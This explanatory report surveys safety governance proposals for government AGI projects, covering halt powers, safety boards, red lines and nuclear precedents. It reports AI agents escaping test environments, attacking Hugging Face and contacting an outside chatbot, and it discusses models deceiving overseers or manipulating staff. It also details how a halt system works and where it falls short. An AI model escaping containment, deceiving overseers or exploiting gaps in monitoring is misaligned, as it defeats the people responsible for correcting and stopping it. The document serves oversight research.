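# Safety Governance Inside Government AGI Projects: Boards, Gates, Reserved Research and Red Teams

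## What is a government AGI project, and does one exist?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A project to build AGI is a government project if a state, alone or with allies, owns it, directs it or controls it by contract. Private companies build the most capable AI models today, and most debate about AI safety concerns how governments should regulate them. A government that built AGI itself would be both developer and regulator, so several authors have proposed rules for a state to impose on its own project, such as a requirement for boards that can halt work. As of early December 2026, the United States has announced no government AGI project, although an official commission has recommended one.

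Developers make an AI model in a training run, a period of weeks or months in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations, but this count understates progress because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over some baseline. A run with ten times the operations of its predecessor and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. A rule that capped only operations would still allow effective compute to grow through better algorithms.

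Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Current methods are imperfect, and the worst outcome safety researchers fear from a failure is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. This could happen before a model is released, because developers use new models internally to write software or run experiments, including experiments that help build the next model. Using a model inside the project, before or without any outside release, is called internal deployment.

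In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts in software by itself) broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, called it the clearest case of AI agents attacking systems without a human telling them to. A safety check at release would not stop an attack that starts during testing. In a government project, the model being tested might be close to military networks or trained in offensive hacking.

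### Forms a project could take

The simplest form of government AGI project is a single centralised programme in which the state employs or commands the researchers, owns the computers and holds the finished model. People who discuss this option usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Even that project relied heavily on contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. A centralised AGI programme would probably depend on companies too, since they have the staff and the data centres.

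A government could instead leave the companies in private hands and take control of what they do, an arrangement known as "soft nationalization". It might begin with a large contract for a special version of a model. Later contracts could require security clearances for staff, government officers on the premises, and official approval for any outside use of the strongest systems. In a crisis, the president could add orders under emergency law. The companies would keep their shareholders and boards, but officials would make more and more of the important decisions. The project would have no clear start date, so outsiders could find it hard to tell whether it existed.

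The third possibility is a multinational body. Several states would pool money and computing power under a treaty and decide together what the project may do, much as European states run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Agreeing on sites, staff, secrecy and access to the results would take time, but no single government could quietly change the rules.

The form of a government AGI project affects who is left to object. A company under contract still has customers, employees who can quit and investors who can sue. A centralised programme has civil servants, soldiers and cleared contractors. In a multinational body, at least the other governments can object.

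### The 2024 recommendation

The best-known official call for a government AGI project is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security.

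The commissioners' definition of AGI contains two standards, the second far higher than the first. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme that met only the first standard could use the definition to justify either declaring success or continuing to scale.

The recommendation asks Congress to take two actions. The first is to give the executive branch authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in a federal system that moves government orders ahead of commercial ones. A chip maker with a DX order would have to fill it before its other customers' orders. Although the recommendation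 refers to the Manhattan Project, its plan would work through private firms, using public money and priority ratings, and it does not settle who would own the resulting model. Neither action concerns safety, and the recommendation contains no test that a model must pass and names nobody who could stop the work.

Congress has no duty to act on the Commission's advice. Others support state control for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wanted the industry out of the hands of "oligarchs", an objection to private owners that has little to do with beating China. Adam Thierer argued against central management or state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer claimed that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, always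 on the ground that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. This dispute is about whether a state should take charge of AI at all, and it leaves open what would restrain a state that did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force whose name could easily be mistaken for that of an AGI project. The name follows an executive order he signed on 29 September, summarised in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage with "super intelligence". Researchers normally reserve that phrase for AI far beyond human ability, but the federal government now uses it for AI of any kind.

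Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). As of that announcement, the Force had no statutory authority, budget or place in government (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Any power it has comes from the president's backing.

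The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last area is the closest to loss of control.

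The meeting did not take up any new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton co-leads a working group on a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, while Michael builds a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The Force's first case involved a test model from the AI company Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but the Force cannot impose penalties itself.

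The one-page accord, signed by six companies, is equally soft and has no penalties or timeline. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted that the companies would form a self-regulatory organisation and that the Force would probably offer it voluntary guidance. Nguyen also expected the Force to consider whether new orders or laws were needed as a backstop.

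Its later work has remained largely about cybersecurity. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed standards for reporting safety incidents and ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose attacks without legal risk. Five days later, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter urging Clayton to convene AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies for a national effort on cyber defence. The letter calls the body the "Super Intelligence Task Force", which is also the name of a separate Justice Department unit. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) describes that unit's job as keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors".

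### Does any government have one?

None of the Force's published tasks is to build a model. The largest federal AI effort is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts its commitments at more than $5 billion across 278 projects. Those projects use AI to speed up scientific research, and AGI is not their stated product. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration's showcase of its AI policy, features the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology, and schemes for schools, but no programme to build AGI. Two years on, the Commission's proposal has not been carried out.

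No government AGI project is publicly known, but one could still exist. The conclusion about the United States rests on what its government has announced, and a classified programme would not be announced. Soft nationalization could also proceed through individual contracts without anyone calling it that. Outside the United States, the answer depends more on definitions, because a ministry can fund research toward general-purpose AI without owning or directing an effort to build AGI.

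### Why the rules would have to sit inside the project

Outsiders do much to hold AI companies to account, though their checks are slow and patchy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late, and Constantin noted that independent researchers had found some of them first. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over agents that escaped their test environments.

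Few of the outside checks on private AI companies would apply to a secret state project. Reporters and independent researchers could not see its systems, and an employee who described a failure to them might commit a crime. The FTC polices businesses and has no authority over a military programme. A court needs someone with a right to sue and evidence it can examine, and the government could contest both in a classified programme. Cleared legislators would still have some access, but they would depend heavily on what officials chose to show them. More of these checks would remain under soft nationalization, because a company is still subject to ordinary law, but fewer would apply as more of its work became classified.

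Outside inspectors with security clearances could feasibly check a government AGI project, but they would need a right to enter the buildings, read the test results and see the models during training. The project's founding law or charter would have to grant that right, so outside inspection would depend on a rule inside the project.

Besides secrecy, a second difficulty is that the officials who want the result would also judge whether it was safe to pursue. The Force already combines these roles in a mild form. Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that it will assess risks while preventing overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Ferguson helps lead the Force, which is meant to coordinate with AI companies, while his agency investigates two of them. Those companies are at least separate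 from the government. In a state project, the safety official, the programme director and any investigator could all answer to the same president.

Such a project would also work under mission pressure, the combined effect of deadlines, secrecy, hierarchy and fear of a rival. When there is a deadline, everyone can see the delay a safety test causes, while the accident it might prevent stays hypothetical. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. In a hierarchy, the person who finds a problem often reports to someone who has promised results to the next level up. People who fear a rival can answer almost any objection by saying that the other side will get there first if work stops.

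Official language already reflects the last of these pressures. The commissioners wrote of "racing" to AGI, and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states that America is in a race and intends to win it. Such language suggests that anyone who refused to proceed on safety grounds would be told about the race, though it does not prove that a project's leaders would overrule the refusal. Private developers also face deadlines and competitors, so government projects differ mostly in the other two pressures. An engineer who loses a safety argument at a company can resign and, within the limits of a contract, talk about it, but one on a classified programme may legally be able only to resign.

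## Who has proposed safety rules for such a project, and what do they propose?

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes the fullest set of safety rules for a government AGI project. It starts from an extreme case in which the US government has moved AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. The rules draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but the paper does not attribute rules to particular interviewees, so readers cannot tell how widely the experts agreed on any of them.

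### Rules for a project that may have to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse says there are four guiding priorities but lists only three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, for instance by tracking whether fixes for deceptive behaviour still work on larger models. It should keep open the option of abandoning a fast push to build AGI. It should also plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists, including how the United States could use its advantage without violence and without taking away its rivals' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that such restraint may be impossible, and in that case would put diplomacy first.

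Most of the seven "safety features" govern what happens inside the project. Technical teams would report to project leaders at fixed intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system US agencies use to rush threat reports to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time of critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one.

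Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but a longer halt would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. A civilian-led board with legal powers from Congress would decide whether to train larger models and how the project could use them internally. To win approval, a team would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

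The proposal also includes an intelligence and planning office that would track foreign progress separately from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Manhattan Project scientists who later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. The office would also prepare for five crises: a US pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a coup from within the project. In a long pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped and seek a treaty. Meanwhile, one of the Energy Department's national laboratories would develop ways to verify such a treaty, including chips that block forbidden computations. This work would reveal little about the AI models, so it could proceed under looser security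 and with foreign partners.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the project cap how much AI speeds up its own research, because if AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep pace. The board would approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could hold.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that following these rules would delay AGI. The project could pass a checkpoint only with a convincing safety case, and researchers do not yet know how to write one for models far more capable than today's, so the project would have to pause until they learn. A government that founded a project to win a race, as the U.S.-China commission recommended, would probably find this the hardest part of the plan to accept. The plan has no rule for cases where a president wants to go ahead after the board has refused.

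### Rules for a project in a race

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI take the race with China as given. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. Their largest concern is Chinese espionage and sabotage. They propose that the project disrupt rival programmes as well as protect itself, partly because a longer lead would give its researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

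They are not confident that control will work. The researchers they spoke to, 12 current or former laboratory staff, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent. These private guesses are too few to establish the size of the risk, but they help explain why a plan so concerned with speed includes conditions for stopping.

Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt if security data suggest a serious breach, if technical data indicate that control will be too difficult under current conditions, or if oversight is at serious risk of failing. Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would have to approve the riskiest training runs. A full-time "ombudsman" for AI control, with deep technical expertise, would report directly to the project's leaders. Researchers who contradicted their managers would have legal protection,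 and everyone would have a duty to report problems. The government would fund a "significant" budget of computing power and talent for control research, because private investors have little reason to fund it.

Several of these ideas are not yet definite rules. Harris and Harris ask how many people should sign off on a major decision, and which decisions count as major, but leave the project's designers to answer. Their ombudsman would have "some amount of authority" over development, which could mean a veto or only the right to attend meetings. They also suggest that the Energy Department supervise the project while private companies run it, and that investors earn returns on any models the project can sell securely. That would give the companies a financial reason to resist the ombudsman.

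The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, opposes a national project and favours an international halt to frontier AI. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), contains about 400 questions, sorted mainly by four scenarios, one of which is a "US National Project". For that scenario the team offers questions instead of rules, such as how the project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. It suggests that project staff test their protocols with fire drills, war games and simulated whistleblowing. It also lists seven ways the project could fail, from losing its lead to an authoritarian seizure of power. In one example, alignment turns out to be easy, but people lose control anyway because the project rushed.

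Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes that the government deliberately build dangerous models years before companies could afford to, so that researchers can study how they fail. The government would compel the leading companies to join a venture under civilian officials, share their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. It would also open large models to outside scientists and train models for its own use.

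Hammond sorted research into tiers, like those for biological laboratories. Companies could continue "green" work freely. For "orange" work, they would have to disclose their plans and accept safety tests and outside audits. "Red" work could take place only in secure government data centres, and the most sensitive of these centres would have no connection to outside networks. The orange tier included models "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Today's frontier models are far more powerful than that, so most frontier training would now be red under the original wording.

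Hammond accepted that such a project might create superintelligence by accident, and preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but the model could still manipulate the staff who talk to it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this danger serious enough to propose that the person on duty to carry out pause orders have no contact with the model.

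### What the proposals leave open

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes an alternative to state ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, but it could still regulate them and stop work on more advanced models until the companies met its standards. Bostrom also considers international projects, such as the one William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, but warns that governments might take a long time to agree on one.

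| Proposal | Who may stop work? | What triggers a stop? | Who may override a stop? | Are resources reserved for safety? | Who tests independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical staff member, briefly; the president; the board | A listed dangerous capability, an imminent threat or the lack of a safety case | Silent on overriding the board | Dedicated safety teams, but no fixed share | An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team |
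| Harris and Harris | Leaders who withhold approval of a major run; possibly the ombudsman | A serious breach, evidence that control is too hard, or failing oversight | Silent | "Significant" compute and talent, with no figure | Outside auditing and evaluation groups, with no stated powers |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Open question | Open question | Silent | Silent on a share | Stress-testing and evaluations, with no named tester |
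| Foundation for American Innovation | Silent | Silent; the tiers decide where work happens | Silent | Some data centres mainly for research into how models work | Outside scientists, and auditors for orange work |
| Bostrom | The host government | Failure to meet government standards | Left to government | Silent | Possibly an oversight board or officials inside the company |

Only Hastings-Woodhouse clearly names people inside the project who could stop it, and none of the proposals gives a figure for safety research. The published copy of the Gladstone report doesn't mention overrides, but the full version may, since the published copy has many redactions, including some in the chapter on control.

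### Would one state project be safer than competing companies?

Supporters of a single project can point to competition between companies, since a developer that stops to fix a safety problem may lose ground to one that does not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also says that this pressure could be strong enough to make projects neglect safety. A single state project could apply one set of thresholds to all the work it controlled, and no domestic competitor could take advantage of a pause. Even MIRI's researchers grant that slowing or halting domestic AI might be simpler after centralisation, because fewer developers would have to coordinate.

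Merging American companies would not end the race with China and might intensify it. MIRI's researchers expect other countries to see a national project as an attempt to build threatening weapons. China might respond with its own project or threaten to sabotage the American one. Secrecy would offer little protection, since everyone Harris and Harris asked about it agreed that the project's energy use would give it away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens to strike.

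Harris and Harris reply that rivals would attack a successful private laboratory too. They think the most likely outcome of the present course is that a foreign state steals an American company's model and sabotages its computers just before the company reaches superintelligence. Their reply is fair for the last stage of a race, when a rival would care more about what the model could do than who owned it. It is weaker for the early stages, because founding a national project would reveal a government's intentions long before the project had a dangerous model. Forethought lists larger and earlier attacks among the possible effects of centralising.

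MIRI's team rated the risk of loss of control as "high" both for a national project and for a continuation of today's light regulation. It rated the risk of misuse as "low" under a national project, down from "high" under light regulation, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. But it raised its ratings for war and lasting authoritarian rule from "mid" to "high". These ratings are one team's judgement, and the team favours a halt. They still point to a weakness in the case for centralising, which is that a single project makes a stop easier to carry out without giving the people in charge any new reason to order one.

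Critics also object to the Manhattan Project comparison. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argued that people in uncertain times reach for historical parallels with an unstated happy ending. The nuclear arms race, for example, reassures them because governments managed it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recalls that the race came close to disaster, with President John F. Kennedy putting the odds of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and even. Hammond defended the comparison more narrowly, as a contrast with calls for a pause. The wartime project set out to master a dangerous technology, and Hammond wanted the same for AI. But the bomb's builders did not have to align it, so the comparison gives little guidance on when an AGI project should stop.

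The nuclear comparison is more useful for thinking about the concentration of power. In the United States, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this to the power of the heads of AI companies, each of whom can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Most of the harm Gibbons describes would come later, from people misusing a released model, whereas nuclear weapons would do their damage directly. A secret state project could avoid that kind of release, but it could also give control of the strongest models to the same person who controls the nuclear arsenal.

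Bostrom makes the broadest case against this concentration, arguing that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. On the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has an equal share) towards 1 (one person has everything), a US project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom's rough estimate for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly less unequal. The figures are also weak evidence about safety, since a person with a few shares in an AGI company could not stop a training run.

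Bostrom's historical evidence is more relevant to a project with a safety board. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Franklin Roosevelt died. Harris and Harris share the worry about concentrated power but consider it just as serious in private laboratories. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the function of the company's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Harris and Harris argue that a US project could at least have checks and public oversight from the start. Adding them later would be harder, because officials who already controlled a powerful AI system would have little reason to accept new limits.

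Other writers care more about ownership than about halting dangerous work. In the R Street Institute essay, Thierer warned that officials in a nationalised industry would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and suggested broad-based taxes or general regulation instead. In the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer objected even to a 5 percent share. People who think AI is advancing too fast to control may not mind the loss of innovation that worries Thierer. They might still regret losing competing approaches to safety, which Hastings-Woodhouse would preserve by giving each line of alignment research its own team.

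In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that public ownership could align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profits. Developers founded both companies because they feared what unrestrained corporate AI would do, but in Schneier and Sanders's view the market then co-opted them. Public ownership would remove shareholders' pressure for revenue, but a state project would still face pressure to achieve its mission.

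Bostrom's shareholder-owned companies would face commercial pressure too. He acknowledges that if several of them compete, one might decline to build a harmful product and another might build it instead. Ordinary regulation might also be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Bostrom therefore suggests that officials might have to work inside the company or sit on a board that monitors it continuously. At the extreme, he suggests, the company might become a public-private partnership. Such a company would look much like one under soft nationalization, except that its investors would have stronger protection against a government takeover.

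## How would a safety board with the power to stop the project work?

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would pass a law giving the board power over training and internal use, and the board's decisions would bind the project's managers. A president could set up a similar board by executive order, but a later order could abolish it.

### Members, jurisdiction and votes

Civilians would lead the board, even though AGI would have obvious military uses. The precedent is the civilian-led Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy in 1945, while the United States was still at war. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many other Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan and explained their objections in the Franck Report and the Szilard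 Petition. On the AGI board, technical experts would be full voting members.

Choosing those experts would be harder than choosing nuclear engineers, because AI researchers do not agree on what makes someone an authority on catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field, and those who had tended to see the risk differently from the rest. A president could therefore appoint a relaxed board or a worried one without naming anyone who looked unqualified. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose people who have worked on loss of control or severe misuse, for instance at METR, the non-profit Redwood Research or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This would exclude people who had never thought about the danger, but opponents could fairly reply that those who choose to work on catastrophic risk usually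 believe in it already.

The board would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors, and could tell technical teams what to report. Its authority would cover technical safety but not strategy, so it could forbid a training run but could not decide whether to negotiate with China afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse intends this limit partly to keep the board from gaining too much power.

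The limit would be difficult to apply. If the project wanted to use a new model for intelligence forecasts, the board could check how often the model invented misleading predictions. But a forecast might also come true because officials acted on it, or alarm a foreign government that learned of it, and those dangers are partly strategic. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody could separate the two areas completely, and that worry about falling behind a rival might unintentionally change how much risk members tolerate. A law could keep intelligence about China out of the board's briefings, but members would still see news about China elsewhere.

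Decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a change in reporting rules, would need a simple majority. More consequential steps, including deploying a new model internally and restarting training after a pause, would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or of the supermajority. If the board had five members, like the nuclear bodies she models it on, the smallest supermajority would be four, so any two members could block such a step.

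### A stop from below

The first person to notice a danger would probably be somebody working directly with the model. Suppose a junior researcher sees a model in training try to break out of its test environment. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the researcher could halt the run immediately, without asking a manager, by calling a designated contact. The contact, a more senior colleague on rotating duty, would carry out the instruction without needing to involve anyone else.

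The researcher would have about an hour to send the project's audit and risk-monitoring teams a report justifying the halt. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If nobody below the board settled the matter, the board would decide whether to extend the pause or restart the run.

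Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical team to present a safety case to the board before training resumes, but also wants staff to resolve concerns at a lower level where they can. A manager who refused to extend a pause after the first hour might therefore restart the run before the board had heard about it. The project's rules would have to settle whether, if nobody makes a decision, the model stays off until someone approves a restart or comes back on when the pause expires.

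A team that wanted to restart quickly might also train away the behaviour that caused the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce the problem, for example by producing a model that deceives its overseers. A run that looked normal again after an hour's work might still be unsafe to continue.

Other industries already give junior staff this kind of power. On a Toyota production line, any worker who suspects a fault can pull an "Andon cable", which stops the line while colleagues deal with it. Many construction and manufacturing firms have "stop work authority" programmes, which let employees refuse dangerous work without punishment. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines adopted a related practice called Crew Resource Management, which includes training junior crew to speak up. Poor communication, particularly from junior to senior crew, was often the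 cause in both simulations and real accidents.

American law offers less support than these examples might suggest. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task they reasonably feared could cause death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a similar right in an AGI project would let a contractor refuse to do the work but not stop everybody else from doing it. The project's own rules would have to create the power to stop everyone.

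A factory worker who pulls the cable can often point to a faulty part, but a researcher on an AGI project might have only a strange passage in a model's written reasoning, which colleagues could interpret in several ways. False alarms would probably be common. But if the researcher had to convince colleagues before stopping the run, resolving a real alarm could take just as long as resolving a false one.

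### Sabotage and pause requests

A foreign agent or an employee who opposed the project could use the same power to slow it down. As an alternative, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that worried staff submit pause requests to the audit or risk-monitoring team, which would have to review them within a short period. The run would continue during the review.

The choice between the two systems depends on how quickly people could lose control of a model. Some researchers worry about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but says that nobody has thoroughly refuted it. She adds that a project could pass a point of no return well before an AI system took over. A request system might work for a danger that builds over days, but it would be little use against one that develops faster than the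 reviewers can read the request.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers immediate halts the more cautious policy, and would limit sabotage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Under that rule, a saboteur who stopped a run for an hour every day would delay it by only about 4 percent of its time, and would soon attract attention. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a halted run could usually restart from a recent copy. These delays seem minor compared with an irreversible loss of control. At least for the project's largest models, the immediate halt looks like the better rule. The project could use requests instead for the many small experiments alongside them.

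### The president's halt and the board's restart

The president could also order an immediate halt without consulting the board. Hastings-Woodhouse intends this power for dangers that technical staff would not be the first to see, such as a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, for security, so the White House could not shut it down remotely. The president would instead send the order to the designated contact, who would carry it out on site.

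Restarting the project would be harder than stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board to resume training, and makes no exception for a pause that the president ordered. The president could therefore stop the project alone but would need the board's support to restart it. The board could not keep it running against the president's wishes, because the president could order another halt.

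This asymmetry favours caution, but it could also draw the board into strategy. Suppose the president stopped a run during a diplomatic crisis, which then passed. The model would be no more dangerous than before, but the board would have to vote again on the run. Members who voted no because they feared provoking the rival would be making a foreign policy decision, which is supposed to be outside their jurisdiction. Congress could avoid this by letting the board's earlier approval take effect again after a purely diplomatic halt. But then somebody would have to decide which halts were purely diplomatic, and a president eager to restart would have a reason to call every halt purely diplomatic.

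### A halt system in use

An order to stop also needs equipment that can carry it out. OpenAI had trouble with this on 20 September 2026, when an agent working on a training task that involved web searches found a flaw in its training environment's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed, so some of the delay may have come from the equipment rather than indecision.

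A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a rule for the most serious alerts. The company calls in its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As on Hastings-Woodhouse's board, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to continue. In September, the job ran for five times the 30-minute limit after the human review began.

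OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company has since built for its research computers. The system is also one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room stops a job by withdrawing its permission to use a model. During research, separate monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can alert staff or stop the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. Whenever a job needs output from a model, it sends a request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks the job's permission and refuses the request if that permission has been withdrawn, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) from the Chinese outlet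 凤凰网. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because the engine keeps a temporary record of recent permissions.

Control Room acts on the shared engine, so it can halt experiments even if researchers forget to include a way to stop them in their own programs. It also "fails closed" for research on OpenAI's most advanced models. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from those jobs until Control Room is working again.

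A government project could install something similar inside an isolated data centre and let the designated contact operate it. It would probably also need a second switch for pre-training, the first stage of training. The system OpenAI describes is for work in which a model produces output, such as evaluations or the later stages of training, when a model learns by attempting tasks. In pre-training, a model learns from existing text and does not have to produce output for a job to use, so refusing requests for output might not stop it.

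The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. If Control Room had existed in September and staff had taken two and a half hours to decide, it would have saved very little time. OpenAI also makes its larger decisions without a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now revising, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI can stop a model quickly, but the framework gives the safety group no power to keep it stopped if the leaders disagree.

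### Two nuclear precedents

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two American nuclear bodies that have similar structures but very different legal powers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial reactors. Each has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and needs three members for a quorum.

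| | DNFSB | NRC | Hastings-Woodhouse's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it oversee? | The government's own nuclear weapons sites | Commercial reactors and nuclear materials | The government's own AGI project |
| What can it do? | Make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject | Make binding rules and settle licensing disputes | Permit or forbid training runs and internal uses |
| What expertise must members have? | Recognised expertise in nuclear safety | The founding act specifies none | Understanding of catastrophic AI risks |
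| How many members did it have in 2026? | One, as of April | Five, as of May | Not applicable |

*Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) says that Congress created the board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the Energy Department was protecting workers and the public. The energy secretary both operates and regulates the weapons sites, and the board's mission is to give the secretary independent analysis and advice. The department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. By law, the board's members must be civilians, and no more than three can belong to the same party, according to the board's website.

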